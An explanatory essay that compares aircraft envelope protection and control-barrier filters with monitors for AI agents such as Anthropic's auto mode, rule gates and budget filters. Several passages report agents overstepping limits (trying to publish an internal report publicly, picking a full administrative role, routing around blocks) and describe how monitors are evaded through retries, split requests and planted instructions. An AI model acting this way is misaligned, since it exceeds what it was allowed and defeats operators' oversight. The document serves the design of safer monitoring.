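In auto mode, the user can lift a soft denial, but the agent cannot. To lift it, the user's request has to describe the action. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of a code project, but "clean up the repo" does not. In AgentLTL's block-and-warn, by contrast, the agent lifts the block itself.

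Auto mode's built-in hard denial blocks data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode responds more mildly when a web page or file seems to contain an attempt to hijack the agent, adding a warning to the agent's context before passing on the content.

The written rules are predictable, but a command can easily fail to match them. A rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push" does not catch the same command with an option placed before "push". The classifier applies rules written in ordinary prose and depends less on exact wording, but nobody can predict its verdict from the command's text alone.

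In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. The outcome was sensible, but this is one of three cases that the company picked to illustrate its own product.

AgentLTL, MAS-Guard and auto mode can all delay a call, comment on it or stop it, but none of them scales it down. Control engineers call this kind of reduction "attenuation", and they have two main ways of replacing a risky command with a safer one.

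### A backup controller that takes over at the boundary

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues class this system as an example of what engineers call the Simplex architecture. A monitor passes the main controller's commands through while they are safe, and otherwise switches to a simple backup controller:

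- if the predicted next state is in the safe set, actual input = desired input;
- otherwise, actual input = backup input.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but it can't brake in time. If a car can brake at a rate b and the wall is a distance d away, its highest safe speed is √(2bd). If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the wall is 25 metres away, that speed is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. The backup controller has to take over before the car exceeds that speed.

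Taking over too early annoys the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers of the F-16 system decided that a takeover does not count as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would scrape the ground.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, applied the idea to language model agents. In a driving simulation, they compared their system with a guardrail that stopped the simulation if it predicted that the next action would cause a collision. The guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended runs before the cars could crash. The cars reached their goal no more often with the guardrail than without it.

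Adding a backup driver to the same guardrail did not help much, because the guardrail often raised the alarm after a crash had become unavoidable. The paper's own system estimated whether a safe way out would still exist after the proposed action, and switched to a recovery action if not. Cars using it reached their goal more often. It had to learn these estimates in a simulator that reliably reported what went wrong, which few operators have for their own file systems.

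For an agent that edits files, the backup action could be to restore a snapshot (a saved copy of the disk). The safe set is then every state from which the snapshot can still be restored. Deleting "renders_old" keeps the system in the safe set, but deleting the snapshot does not, even though it does no immediate damage.

### The smallest change that keeps the system safe

A Simplex monitor discards the original command when it switches. The alternative is a filter that changes the command as little as safety allows. Hobbs and colleagues write it as:

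u_act = the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to BC(x, u) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the desired input, u_act is the actual input and x is the state. ‖u − u_des‖² is the squared distance between a candidate input u and the desired one. BC is the barrier condition that a safe input must satisfy, and a system may have several. When the desired input satisfies every barrier condition, the distance is zero and the input passes unchanged.

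The condition usually comes from a control barrier function, h(x), which measures how far the system is from its limit. It is positive inside the safe region and zero on the edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the theory for systems that change continuously. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) gives a version for systems that move in steps, which suits an agent's tool calls better:

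h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

Each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. After k steps the margin is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times the original, so it never becomes negative. With a small γ the filter starts to restrain the system far from the limit, while with γ = 1 it acts only when the next step would cross the limit. This works only if, at every step, some permitted input satisfies the condition.

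Engineers also mix the two methods. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a flight-test project that blended the commands of a modified F-16's pilot or AI with those of a backup controller, in proportions that depended on the remaining margin. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), many self-driving cars filter small deviations and switch to a backup only when no adjustment of the original plan would be safe.

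Researchers disagree about which method is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with chatter (rapid back-and-forth changes in the output) and expect smooth changes from a filter. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chattering as a drawback of filters. They say Simplex can be too cautious, because it can use only the region where engineers have proved that the backup controller works.

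*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes the same kind of filter adjusting the commands of a language model that operates a machine before they reach the hardware. A steering angle or a motor speed is a number, so the nearest safe value is easy to define. A few of the actions that office and coding agents take also involve numbers, most clearly amounts of money.

### A budget of 100 units

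An agent has 100 units of budget left and keeps asking for 40. The safety margin h is simply the remaining budget, r. If the agent spends u, the margin becomes r − u, and the barrier condition is:

r − u ≥ (1 − γ) × r, which simplifies to u ≤ γ × r

The filter therefore grants the request or γ × r, whichever is smaller. The table compares two versions of the filter with a hard cap, which refuses any request that exceeds the remaining budget.

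| | Hard cap | Filter with γ = 1 | Filter with γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request for 40 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Second request | 40 | 40 | 18.75 |
| Third request | Refused | 20 | 14.06 |
| Budget left | 20 | 0 | 42.19 |

The hard cap intervenes only once, when the agent has already spent 80 units. The filter that allows a quarter of the remainder intervenes at the first request, and the agent has spent 43.75 units when the third request arrives. An operator who checks at that point has much more left to protect than under the hard cap. The filter intervenes later if requests are smaller. If the agent asked for 10 units at a time, the filter would grant the first seven requests in full and start trimming at the eighth.

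The filter's grants never reach zero, but they soon become too small to be useful, and the tenth is less than 2 units. A partial grant's value depends on what the agent is buying. An agent can do 25 units' worth of work with 25 units of computing time, but 25 units won't buy a software licence that costs 40. In that case, the hard cap lets the agent buy two licences, while an agent that keeps trying under the filter can spend most of the budget without buying one.

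The filter is also easier to get around when it is applied to an agent, because an agent decides how often to call its tools, whereas a flight computer's steps follow a clock. An agent trying to get 40 units can ask twice in quick succession and receive 43.75. To limit the rate of spending, the operator must also tie the rule to time, for instance by allowing a quarter of the remainder per hour however many requests the agent makes.

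Pandya and colleagues used the same kind of margin, budget minus cart total, for a shopping agent. The agent had to bring an overfull cart under $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. A small model trained as a guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while the same model without that training succeeded from five. GPT-4o, with no special training, also succeeded from seven. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems. In this task, an agent that removes five cheap items can run out of removals and still be over budget, so a budget monitor sometimes has to plan ahead.

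### When an action has no half-strength

An agent can either send an email or not send it, so the permitted inputs are "send" and "do nothing". When sending is unsafe, the nearest safe input is to do nothing, so the filter behaves exactly like a veto. The same is true of deleting a folder, publishing a document or approving a contract.

A middle option therefore has to come from outside the filter. The formula does not help in choosing one, because there is no natural measure of distance between actions such as deleting a folder and moving it to the recycle bin. Four kinds of substitute are common.

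A monitor can **narrow the scope** of an action, keeping the same kind of action but applying it to less. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch. A monitor able to substitute a billing-only role could have completed the task in one step. This works when the request makes clear how much access the task needs, as this one did. A request such as "Free some space" is much less clear about the intended scope.

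Some tools offer a **dry run**, which lists what a command would do without doing it. The monitor can run this first and give the list to the agent or the operator, who may notice, for example, that the folder "renders_old" contains last week's work. Auto mode takes a related precaution by giving its classifier the current state of the project before a command that could discard uncommitted changes to code. A dry run can go out of date if the files change before the real command runs, and payments usually can't be tested this way.

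The monitor can **delay** an action, for example by holding an email for ten minutes or a deletion for a day. The action itself doesn't change, but there is time to cancel it. A delay is useful only if someone checks the action during that time or new information could arrive. If an agent runs overnight with nobody watching, a ten-minute hold on an email only makes it go out ten minutes later.

The agent can replace an action with a reversible equivalent, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message, changing a copy of the code instead of the shared version, or moving a folder instead of deleting it. This is often the best substitute, but it may not achieve the purpose of the original action. For example, moving a folder to the recycle bin doesn't free any disk space.

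An operator can combine these substitutes. The monitor could move "renders_old" to the recycle bin at once, tell the agent and the operator, and delete it permanently after a week unless someone objects. The risk then rises in stages. But if a program is about to fail because the disk is full, a week is too long to wait, and the monitor has to allow the deletion, refuse it or ask.

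## Predictable behaviour at the limit

Predictability, the first of the four tests, matters to operators as well as to the pilot or agent being limited. A pilot needs to know what a full pull on the stick will do. An agent needs to be able to predict which calls the monitor will stop so that it can plan to avoid them, and the operator needs the same information before leaving the agent alone overnight.

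A predictable limit can still be wrong. If a monitor blocked every deletion made on a Tuesday, its decisions would be easy to predict, but most of the blocks would be mistakes. A careful human reviewer might be right almost every time and still be hard to predict in a close case.

### Two ways to pull up from the ground

The Air Line Pilots Association tested how each kind of limit affects a pilot's ability to escape from rising ground. Four members of its design committee flew a Boeing 777-300, and three of them also flew an Airbus A330-200, each from the manufacturer's test centre. All four were airline pilots, and two had a background in air force test flying. None held a rating on either aircraft, but the three who flew the A330 had experience of the similar A320. They practised in simulators first, then flew for just over two hours in the Airbus and nearly five in the Boeing. Rogers,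 who led the team, published the results in March 1999.

Each manoeuvre began in a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, and an altitude well above the real ground represented the terrain. The pilots compared two pull-ups. The standard one, which the industry had developed for aircraft without envelope protection, raises the nose at 3 degrees per second to about 17 degrees. In the aggressive one, the A330 pilot pulled the stick fully back and left the rest of the manoeuvre to the computer, whereas the 777 pilot pulled hard while watching a mark on the display that shows where the stall warning will begin.

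| Aircraft and configuration | Pull-up | Nose-up rate (degrees per second) | Height lost (feet) | Time below entry height (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing | Standard | 3.2 | 75 | 7.8 |
| A330, landing | Full back stick | 6.0 | 35 | 5.3 |
| A330, clean | Standard | 3.2 | 68 | 5.7 |
| A330, clean | Full back stick | 5.5 | 40 | 3.4 |
| 777, landing | Smooth | 4.0 | 50 | 5.7 |
| 777, landing | Aggressive | 7.6 | 67 | 4.8 |
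| 777, clean | Smooth | 3.5 | 80 | 4.7 |
| 777, clean | Aggressive | 6.0 | 60 | 3.1 |

In the A330's landing configuration, the aircraft lost 35 feet with full back stick and 75 feet with the standard pull-up, according to the report's text and chart. The report's results table gives 52 and 82 feet, which reduces the difference from 40 feet to 30. When the aircraft flown with the standard pull-up had just regained its entry height, the one with full back stick was already 115 feet above that height.

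Most of that advantage came from how quickly the lift built up. An aircraft sinking at speed v that immediately reaches load factor n loses about v² / (2(n − 1)g) of height before it stops sinking. The sink speed was 25 feet per second, and the recorded load factors were 1.44 g with full back stick and 1.38 g with the standard pull-up. The formula gives losses of 22 and 26 feet, a difference of 4 feet. The rest of the gap came from the time each pilot took to reach the load factor. A pilot who trusts the computer to prevent a stall can pull without hesitating.

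The 777's results were less consistent. In the landing configuration, the aggressive pull-up lost more height than the smooth one, although it got the aircraft back to its entry height sooner. The simulator had predicted an improvement. In the aggressive pull-up, the pilot raised the nose to 30 degrees and set off the stall warning. The aircraft gained 900 feet and then stopped climbing, at 105 knots with full thrust.

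Rogers concluded that the soft limits had no distinct advantage in this manoeuvre, and that pilots reached their target more quickly and more consistently in the Airbus. The published figures support the first claim better than the second, because each row of the table describes a single run and consistency can only be judged across repeated runs. The A330 pilots did repeat some manoeuvres, but the claim about consistency rests mainly on their impressions, including that holding an exact nose angle in the standard pull-up took extra work.

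Comparing the two aircraft is harder still. They differed in weight, engines and speed, and late changes to the test plan complicated the matching. The altitude charts also stop after 16 seconds at most, too early to show how much speed a steep climb eventually loses. The cleanest comparison, between the two pull-ups in the A330, shows that pilots should use a hard limit fully when they have one, but not that a hard limit is better than a soft one.

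### A limit that pilots did not use

Before the test, no US airline followed Airbus's instruction to pull the stick fully back. According to Rogers, none thought it prudent. In the Flight Test Safety talk *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022), Terry Lutz, one of the test pilots, who later worked for Airbus, said another reason was that the airlines wanted their pilots to fly the same pull-up in every type of aircraft.

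That is also a reasonable form of predictability, because a pilot who moves between aircraft types has only one procedure to remember. But using a single procedure gave up part of the performance that the hard limit made available. The standard pull-up was also difficult to fly as written, since no cockpit instrument shows how fast the nose is rising. The test pilots tended to underestimate the rate at higher speeds and judged the 3-degree target impractical for airline use.

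United Airlines changed its procedure as a result of the test. The union recommended full back stick on Airbus types, even though its pilots preferred soft limits, or hard limits with an override, in case designers had failed to foresee a situation. The recommendation is compatible with that preference because it concerns how to fly an existing aircraft, not how to design the next one.

A limit has to be believable as well as consistent. Airbus also designs how the aircraft feels so that pilots keep pulling back on the stick. As a wing approaches the stall, the disturbed air makes the aircraft shake. Lutz said Airbus allows no more than 0.2 g of this buffeting at the pilot's seat, because a pilot who felt more might expect a stall and relax the stick just when the aircraft needed to climb.

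### The last pull over the Hudson

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 flew into a flock of geese after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board got out. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), describes a hard limit that prevented a stall but also responded in a way pilots had not learned to expect.

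The captain thought he had stayed safely above the lowest speed the automatic thrust would allow, about 145 knots with the flaps partly extended. The flight recorder showed the speed falling from about 180 knots to 125 at touchdown. Ground-proximity alerts sounded repeatedly during the descent and take priority over the A320's low-energy voice alert, so the low-energy alert never sounded.

In the last 150 feet, the aircraft was slow enough to activate its angle-of-attack protection. The captain pulled back progressively below 100 feet and had the stick against its stop in the last 50. He was trying to flare, or raise the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. Holding the stick fully back normally commands alpha max, the highest angle of attack the protection allows, but the aircraft did not reach it. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* puts the angle of attack at about 13 degrees at touchdown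 and states that the protection inhibited the flare.

The cause was an extra term in the control law that damps the phugoid, a slow exchange of height and speed. The investigators' performance study found that this term weakened the aircraft's response as the captain pulled harder, as quoted by users of a pilots' forum in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*.

The damping term's effect on the landing is hard to determine. The aircraft met the water on a path 3.4 degrees below horizontal, whereas Airbus had assumed 0.5 degrees when it certified the A320 for ditching. But in the NTSB's simulator trials, pilots who aimed for 0.5 degrees came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees in 11 of the 12 usable runs. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who approached fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the speed fall. Most pilots would probably have landed about as steeply as the captain did,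 but the simulator presumably had the same damping term, so the trials cannot isolate its effect.

The captain could rely on the aircraft not to stall, even with the stick fully back a few feet above the river. But a full pull did not always produce the maximum angle of attack, because the aircraft could weaken stick inputs, and this mattered in the seconds before touchdown. The NTSB concluded that training pilots on this weakening would help them understand the aircraft's response, and recommended that the FAA require Airbus operators to teach it.

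### What the stall record can and cannot settle

Niedermeier and Lambregts cite 27 stall accidents, none of them in a fly-by-wire aircraft. This makes it plausible that envelope protection prevents stalls, but it is much weaker evidence about hard limits in particular.

"Fly-by-wire" covers several designs. By the time Niedermeier and Lambregts wrote, Airbus had delivered about 6,300 fly-by-wire airliners with hard limits, Boeing about 1,000 with soft limits, and Embraer about 800 with much simpler control laws. All of them share the clean record, so it can't be used to rank them. The figures are also totals rather than rates, and without the number of flights each group made, nobody can tell how many stalls to expect in the smaller fleets by chance. The fly-by-wire aircraft were also newer, so other improvements may explain part of the difference, as with Airbus's 89% figure.

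Lutz presented a comparison within one manufacturer, which avoids part of this problem. Up to about 2010, the fatal accident rate of Airbus's older wide-body aircraft was roughly flat, while that of its fly-by-wire family fell steeply after a few early A320 crashes. But the A320 had its hard limits from the start, so something else must explain at least part of the later fall, perhaps growing experience, better training or the small number of early flights.

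### Fixed rules and model judgement

For an AI agent, the choice that most affects predictability is between fixed rules and a language model that judges each call. *Reason Less, Verify More* describes a fixed rule, or gate, as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, state of the database) → allow or reject

A gate always gives the same verdict on the same inputs, so an operator can run a new one over last month's calls and see exactly what it would have stopped. But the agent can predict the verdict only if it knows the rule and has read the relevant records.

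A language model acting as the monitor can weigh circumstances that no one wrote into a rule, but its verdict on the same call may vary. If it blocks a harmful call 90% of the time and each verdict is independent, an agent that tries three times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Real verdicts on identical calls are probably not independent, so the true figure may be lower. An operator could store each verdict and reuse it when the agent repeats the call unchanged. A fixed rule gives the same verdict on every repeat, although an agent may still find a wording that the rule does not cover.

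*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on an agent that handles customer requests for a simulated airline. The agent had a written policy to follow, but its tools would carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbade. For example, cancelling an ineligible ticket produced no error. With a small model, gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the observed failures were silent in this way, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error.

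Four added gates checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the allowance, whether the agent was trying to change the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before editing it. When a gate rejected a call, the database stayed unchanged and the agent received the reason.

Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from 4 to 21 percentage points. A second set of 750 attempts per condition gave almost the same result, with success rising from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate intervened, and success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

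The agent's reliability improved even more. Gates raised the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all five attempts from 8% to 26%. An operator normally runs a task once and cannot see which attempts would have failed, so this measure reflects predictability better than the average does. Even with gates, the agent is too unreliable to handle an airline's bookings unsupervised.

A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. The size of this gain is much less certain, because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the run and the lower bound of the gain's confidence interval was 0.4 points.

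Their audit of the individual gates shows that consistency is weak evidence of correctness. The cancellation and baggage gates were both fully deterministic. None of the 161 calls that the cancellation gate stopped belonged to the correct solution, but 40 of the 42 calls that the baggage gate stopped did. They audited five gates, including one they left out of the main test, and success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate.

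Fixed rules also resist persuasion. In one task, the user invented circumstances to try to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16 in every comparison. The gate checked the booking record, not the user's story.

The experiment did not include a language model acting as the monitor, so it cannot show that gates are better than one. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, all in one domain. In a retail test where the tools already rejected forbidden requests, gates brought no benefit. The researchers also designed the gates to let a call through if the gates' own code crashed, so the guarantee holds only while that code works. Gates suit only rules that a program can decide from the records, so they can't be used to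 decide whether a user would miss a deleted folder.

Part of the gain may have come from the reasons that the gates returned, which told the agent where the limit was. Reddy and colleagues did not test refusals without reasons for comparison. Even with these reasons, the agent kept running into the same gate on one task and failed all five attempts.

### Working right up to the line

A sharp limit is easier to learn than a vague one, and an agent that has learned it wastes fewer calls. However, anyone who knows exactly where the limit is may work right up to it.

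Pilots do fly at the limit, sometimes with good reason. Lutz recalled that when Airbus took the A380 to the Oshkosh air show in 2009, the FAA would not allow display manoeuvres at more than 45 degrees of bank. The flight computers already held the aircraft to 45 degrees in those manoeuvres, so the crew could move the stick anywhere without breaking the rule. The escape manoeuvre with the stick held fully back also depends on flying at the limit.

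This is safe because Airbus leaves a margin between the limit and the stall. Its test pilots find the stall angle in each configuration, set alpha max below it with an allowance for overshoot, and then test the limit with increasingly abrupt manoeuvres. Even so, a pilot from one of the certifying authorities tried a combination that Airbus had not planned for, a rapid slowdown followed by full back stick, and Airbus had to adjust the tuning slightly.

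Relying on a protective limit is dangerous if the limit fails. In 2008, an A320 crashed on a check flight from Perpignan, France. The crew deliberately let the aircraft slow down to see its angle-of-attack protection work, but two of the three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen in place, so the protection never activated and the aircraft stalled. Niedermeier and Lambregts note that the crew had no rigorous test plan. If the crew had intended to stay well clear of the stall, they would not have needed the protection at that moment.

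For agents, the strength of the objection depends on where the harm begins. A booking is either eligible for cancellation or it isn't, and an agent gains nothing by choosing one that only just qualifies. A spending cap is similar if the operator sets it at a loss they would accept, because spending 99 units out of 100 is then within what they agreed to.

A limit on the size of a deletion is different, because size only roughly tracks harm. If a monitor blocks the deletion of any folder larger than 10 gigabytes, an agent can still delete two 6-gigabyte folders and remove more data than the rule was meant to allow. Capping the running total closes that gap, and the operator can set the cap well below the amount whose loss would be harmful, much as Airbus sets alpha max below the stall. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether agents creep towards such limits. In the study of transaction agents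 that Dantas and colleagues describe, blocked agents found other unsafe routes, which suggests that evading a limit may be a bigger problem than approaching it.

Keeping the limit vague would not reliably restrain agents. A cautious agent would give up useful work to stay clear of it, and a persistent one could keep trying until a call went through.

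## Interventions triggered by wrong information

A perfectly predictable limit can still act at the wrong moment because it responds to a measurement, which may be wrong. Suppose a limit is meant to act when a quantity x exceeds L, but the computer has only an estimate, x + e, where e is the error. The computer intervenes without cause whenever x is below L but x + e is above it.

Under a soft limit, a pilot who can see the horizon or a second instrument can overrule a bad estimate. Under a hard limit, the pilot has the same evidence and no way to use it. This is a serious objection to hard limits, and four cases test it. Two involve Airbus protections, and two involve Boeing aircraft whose pilots could in principle overpower the automation. (At Perpignan and on Air France 447, bad sensor data took protection away instead of setting it off.)

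### Bilbao, 2001: a working sensor and a bad forecast

On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people on board was landing at Bilbao in gusty wind. In the last seconds, both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks to flare, but the nose did not rise. The aircraft hit the runway slightly nose down, descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, and the nose gear collapsed. Everyone survived, but the aircraft was damaged beyond economic repair.

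CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), the report of Spain's accident investigation commission, traces the failure to the trigger. With the flaps fully extended, angle-of-attack protection should have begun at 12°. The actual angle never went above 10°. But the software compared the threshold with a forecast:

anticipated angle = current angle + rate of change × f

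The factor f depended on how far back the stick was. It was 0 up to 5°, then rose steadily to 1 at 10°. When f was 1, the forecast in effect extended one second ahead.

Suppose the angle of attack is 9° and rising at 4° per second. With the stick 7.5° back, f is 0.5, the forecast is 11° and the protection does not start. With the stick more than 10° back, the forecast is 13° and the protection starts. At Bilbao, a gust raised the angle of attack while the trainee who was flying and the captain who was supervising both pulled back. The A320 adds the two sidestick inputs together, and their sum soon passed 10°. CIAIAC judged that the protection would probably not have started if only one of them had pulled.

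A tailwind then reduced the airspeed. The software probably treated the loss of speed as the start of a phugoid and lowered the nose, using the same kind of damping that weakened the captain's flare over the Hudson. A pilot had to push the stick forward to switch the protection off, which is the opposite of what pilots normally do when they are about to hit a runway.

Airbus had added the forecast to catch very aggressive pulls sooner. In simulations with older software that lacked it, investigators could not reproduce the accident. Airbus removed the forecast and changed the release condition below 200 feet, so that the protection switches off if the stick is less than 8° back and the angle is more than 2° below the threshold. In one earlier incident, in 1999, the protection had activated incorrectly on an A320 landing in turbulence in Canada, and the aircraft touched down short and struck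 construction barriers.

The objection to hard limits holds at Bilbao, but the wrong information there came from a calculation that Airbus had added for safety, so a better sensor would not have helped.

### Learmonth, 2008: one bad unit out of three

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send false spikes in its readings. Two minutes later, the aircraft suddenly pitched down and threw unrestrained people against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

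An A330 has three angle-of-attack readings so that one bad reading cannot do this. ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) explains how the spikes got through:

1. The first spike differed sharply from the other readings, so the software ignored it and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended within a second. Had it lasted longer, the software would have rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.
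3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, the software took the average of sensors 1 and 2 for one sample, without comparing them with sensor 3.
4. A second spike was present at that moment.

In the reconstruction of the first pitch-down, sensor 1 gave 50.6° and sensor 2 gave 2.3°, so the average was about 26°. The range check that ends normal law did not trigger, because its limit was 30°.

Taking the middle of the three readings would have given roughly the correct 2.3°. Airbus used the middle value for most other measurements, but it averaged here because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor on the left. Averaging protected against this plausible error but left the system vulnerable to a much more unusual one.

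The false value moved the elevator by 10°. Angle-of-attack protection contributed 4°, and a separate function that counters a nose-up tendency at high speed contributed the other 6°. The captain immediately pulled back on his stick, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. In the second event, the delay was about 2.8 seconds.

The protection had full authority, but only briefly, and Airbus had restricted it near the ground. Below 500 feet, it waited two seconds before acting, which was longer than any spike the software would tolerate. In simulations of a false trigger just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet. The ATSB thought an outcome worse than the one at Learmonth was very unlikely.

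It was also the only known case of this design flaw affecting an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the 10⁻⁷ per hour that certification rules allowed for a failure of this severity. The count covers one flaw in one family of aircraft and excludes the Bilbao accident, so it is weak evidence of how often hard limits misfire in general. Airbus has since redesigned the calculation.

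### Perth, 2005: a discarded sensor comes back

A Boeing 777 with soft limits also had an upset, three years before Learmonth. On 1 August 2005, it was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when the display showed it close to both its overspeed limit and its stall speed. The nose pitched up. The aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, the indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning went off.

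ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the fault to June 2001, when one of the six accelerometers in the aircraft's air data unit failed. It produced high readings, whereas most failed accelerometers produce zero. The software excluded it, and the aircraft kept flying, as the design allowed. But the software did not check the stored record of the failure when the unit restarted. When a second accelerometer failed in 2005, the software excluded that one and began using the first one again.

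The wrong acceleration values reached the autopilot and the primary flight computer. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but the automatic throttle added thrust. He pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and the nose rose again. Later, he tried each autopilot in turn, and each time the aircraft banked and pitched down. With both autopilots off, he had no more trouble controlling the aircraft and landed safely at Perth.

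An aircraft with soft limits depends on the same kind of data and can also act on bad data, as the Perth incident shows. The ATSB does not attribute any of the incident to the soft limits themselves, the 777's stall and bank protection. Being able to disconnect the autopilot helped the pilot, but he first had to work out which indications were false. Boeing had given 777 crews no checklist for unreliable airspeed because its designers expected the redundant unit to handle such faults by itself.

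The flight computer made the first pitch-up less severe by comparing the accelerations with those from a backup unit and using a middle value. Boeing had kept this safeguard even though tests during development had suggested that the errors it was meant to moderate could not occur.

### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: an intervention that kept coming back

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which made the control column feel lighter at high angles of attack. To compensate, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS responded to a high angle of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

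On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again with the electric trim switches on his control column. MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot stopped trimming, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A pilot could stop MCAS altogether with two cutout switches, and another crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before the crash. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the pilots on the crash flight also had to deal with false warnings about stall, speed and altitude. Pulling the column back, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

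In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew about the cutout switches and used them. By then, the stabiliser was so far out of position and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died.

Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column.

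### Sensor, trigger, authority and repetition

| Case | Was the sensor data wrong? | Fault in the trigger logic | Could the pilot overcome it? | Did it repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilbao | No | Counted a gust as an approaching stall | Not by pulling | Stayed active until touchdown |
| Learmonth | Yes, from one of three units | Skipped a comparison after 1.2 seconds | Not for about 2 to 3 seconds | Twice |
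| Perth | Yes, from a failed accelerometer | Forgot that the accelerometer had failed | Yes, by disconnecting the automation | Yes, while the automation was in use |
| 737 MAX | Yes, from one sensor | Ignored the second sensor | In principle | Again and again |

These cases support only part of the objection. Hard limits turned bad information into movements that the pilots could not override, twice for two or three seconds at Learmonth and once throughout the flare at Bilbao. But pilots were supposed to be able to overpower the system that killed 346 people. An intervention that pilots can override is still dangerous if it returns every few seconds and each correction takes time and attention.

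The four causes also need different repairs. More sensors would have helped the MAX, but extra sensors did not prevent Learmonth and were irrelevant at Bilbao. A monitor for an AI agent can fail in each of these ways too. Its "sensor" is the information it receives about the task, its trigger is a rule or a model's judgement, and a mistaken block may repeat each time the agent retries. Auto mode switches to manual approval after three blocks in a row, which limits repetition much as the revised MCAS does.

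### What a monitor can see

Auto mode's classifier judges an action from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else, including the agent's explanations and the results its tools return, because an agent's claim that a deletion was safe could influence the classifier's decision, as could instructions planted in a malicious web page. But without this information, if the user never mentioned a job called "abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

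Giving a monitor more information can make it less accurate. When Anthropic tested a version of the monitor that also read the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on real cases of overreach. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest cases, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Some extra information helped. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The useful additions were mostly facts that the agent could not simply assert, so they gave the classifier an independent check,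 as a second sensor does on a 737.

In the published results, a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach. A slower check of the flagged calls then cut false positives to 0.4%, but it also let through some overreach that the filter had caught, which raised the miss rate to 17%.

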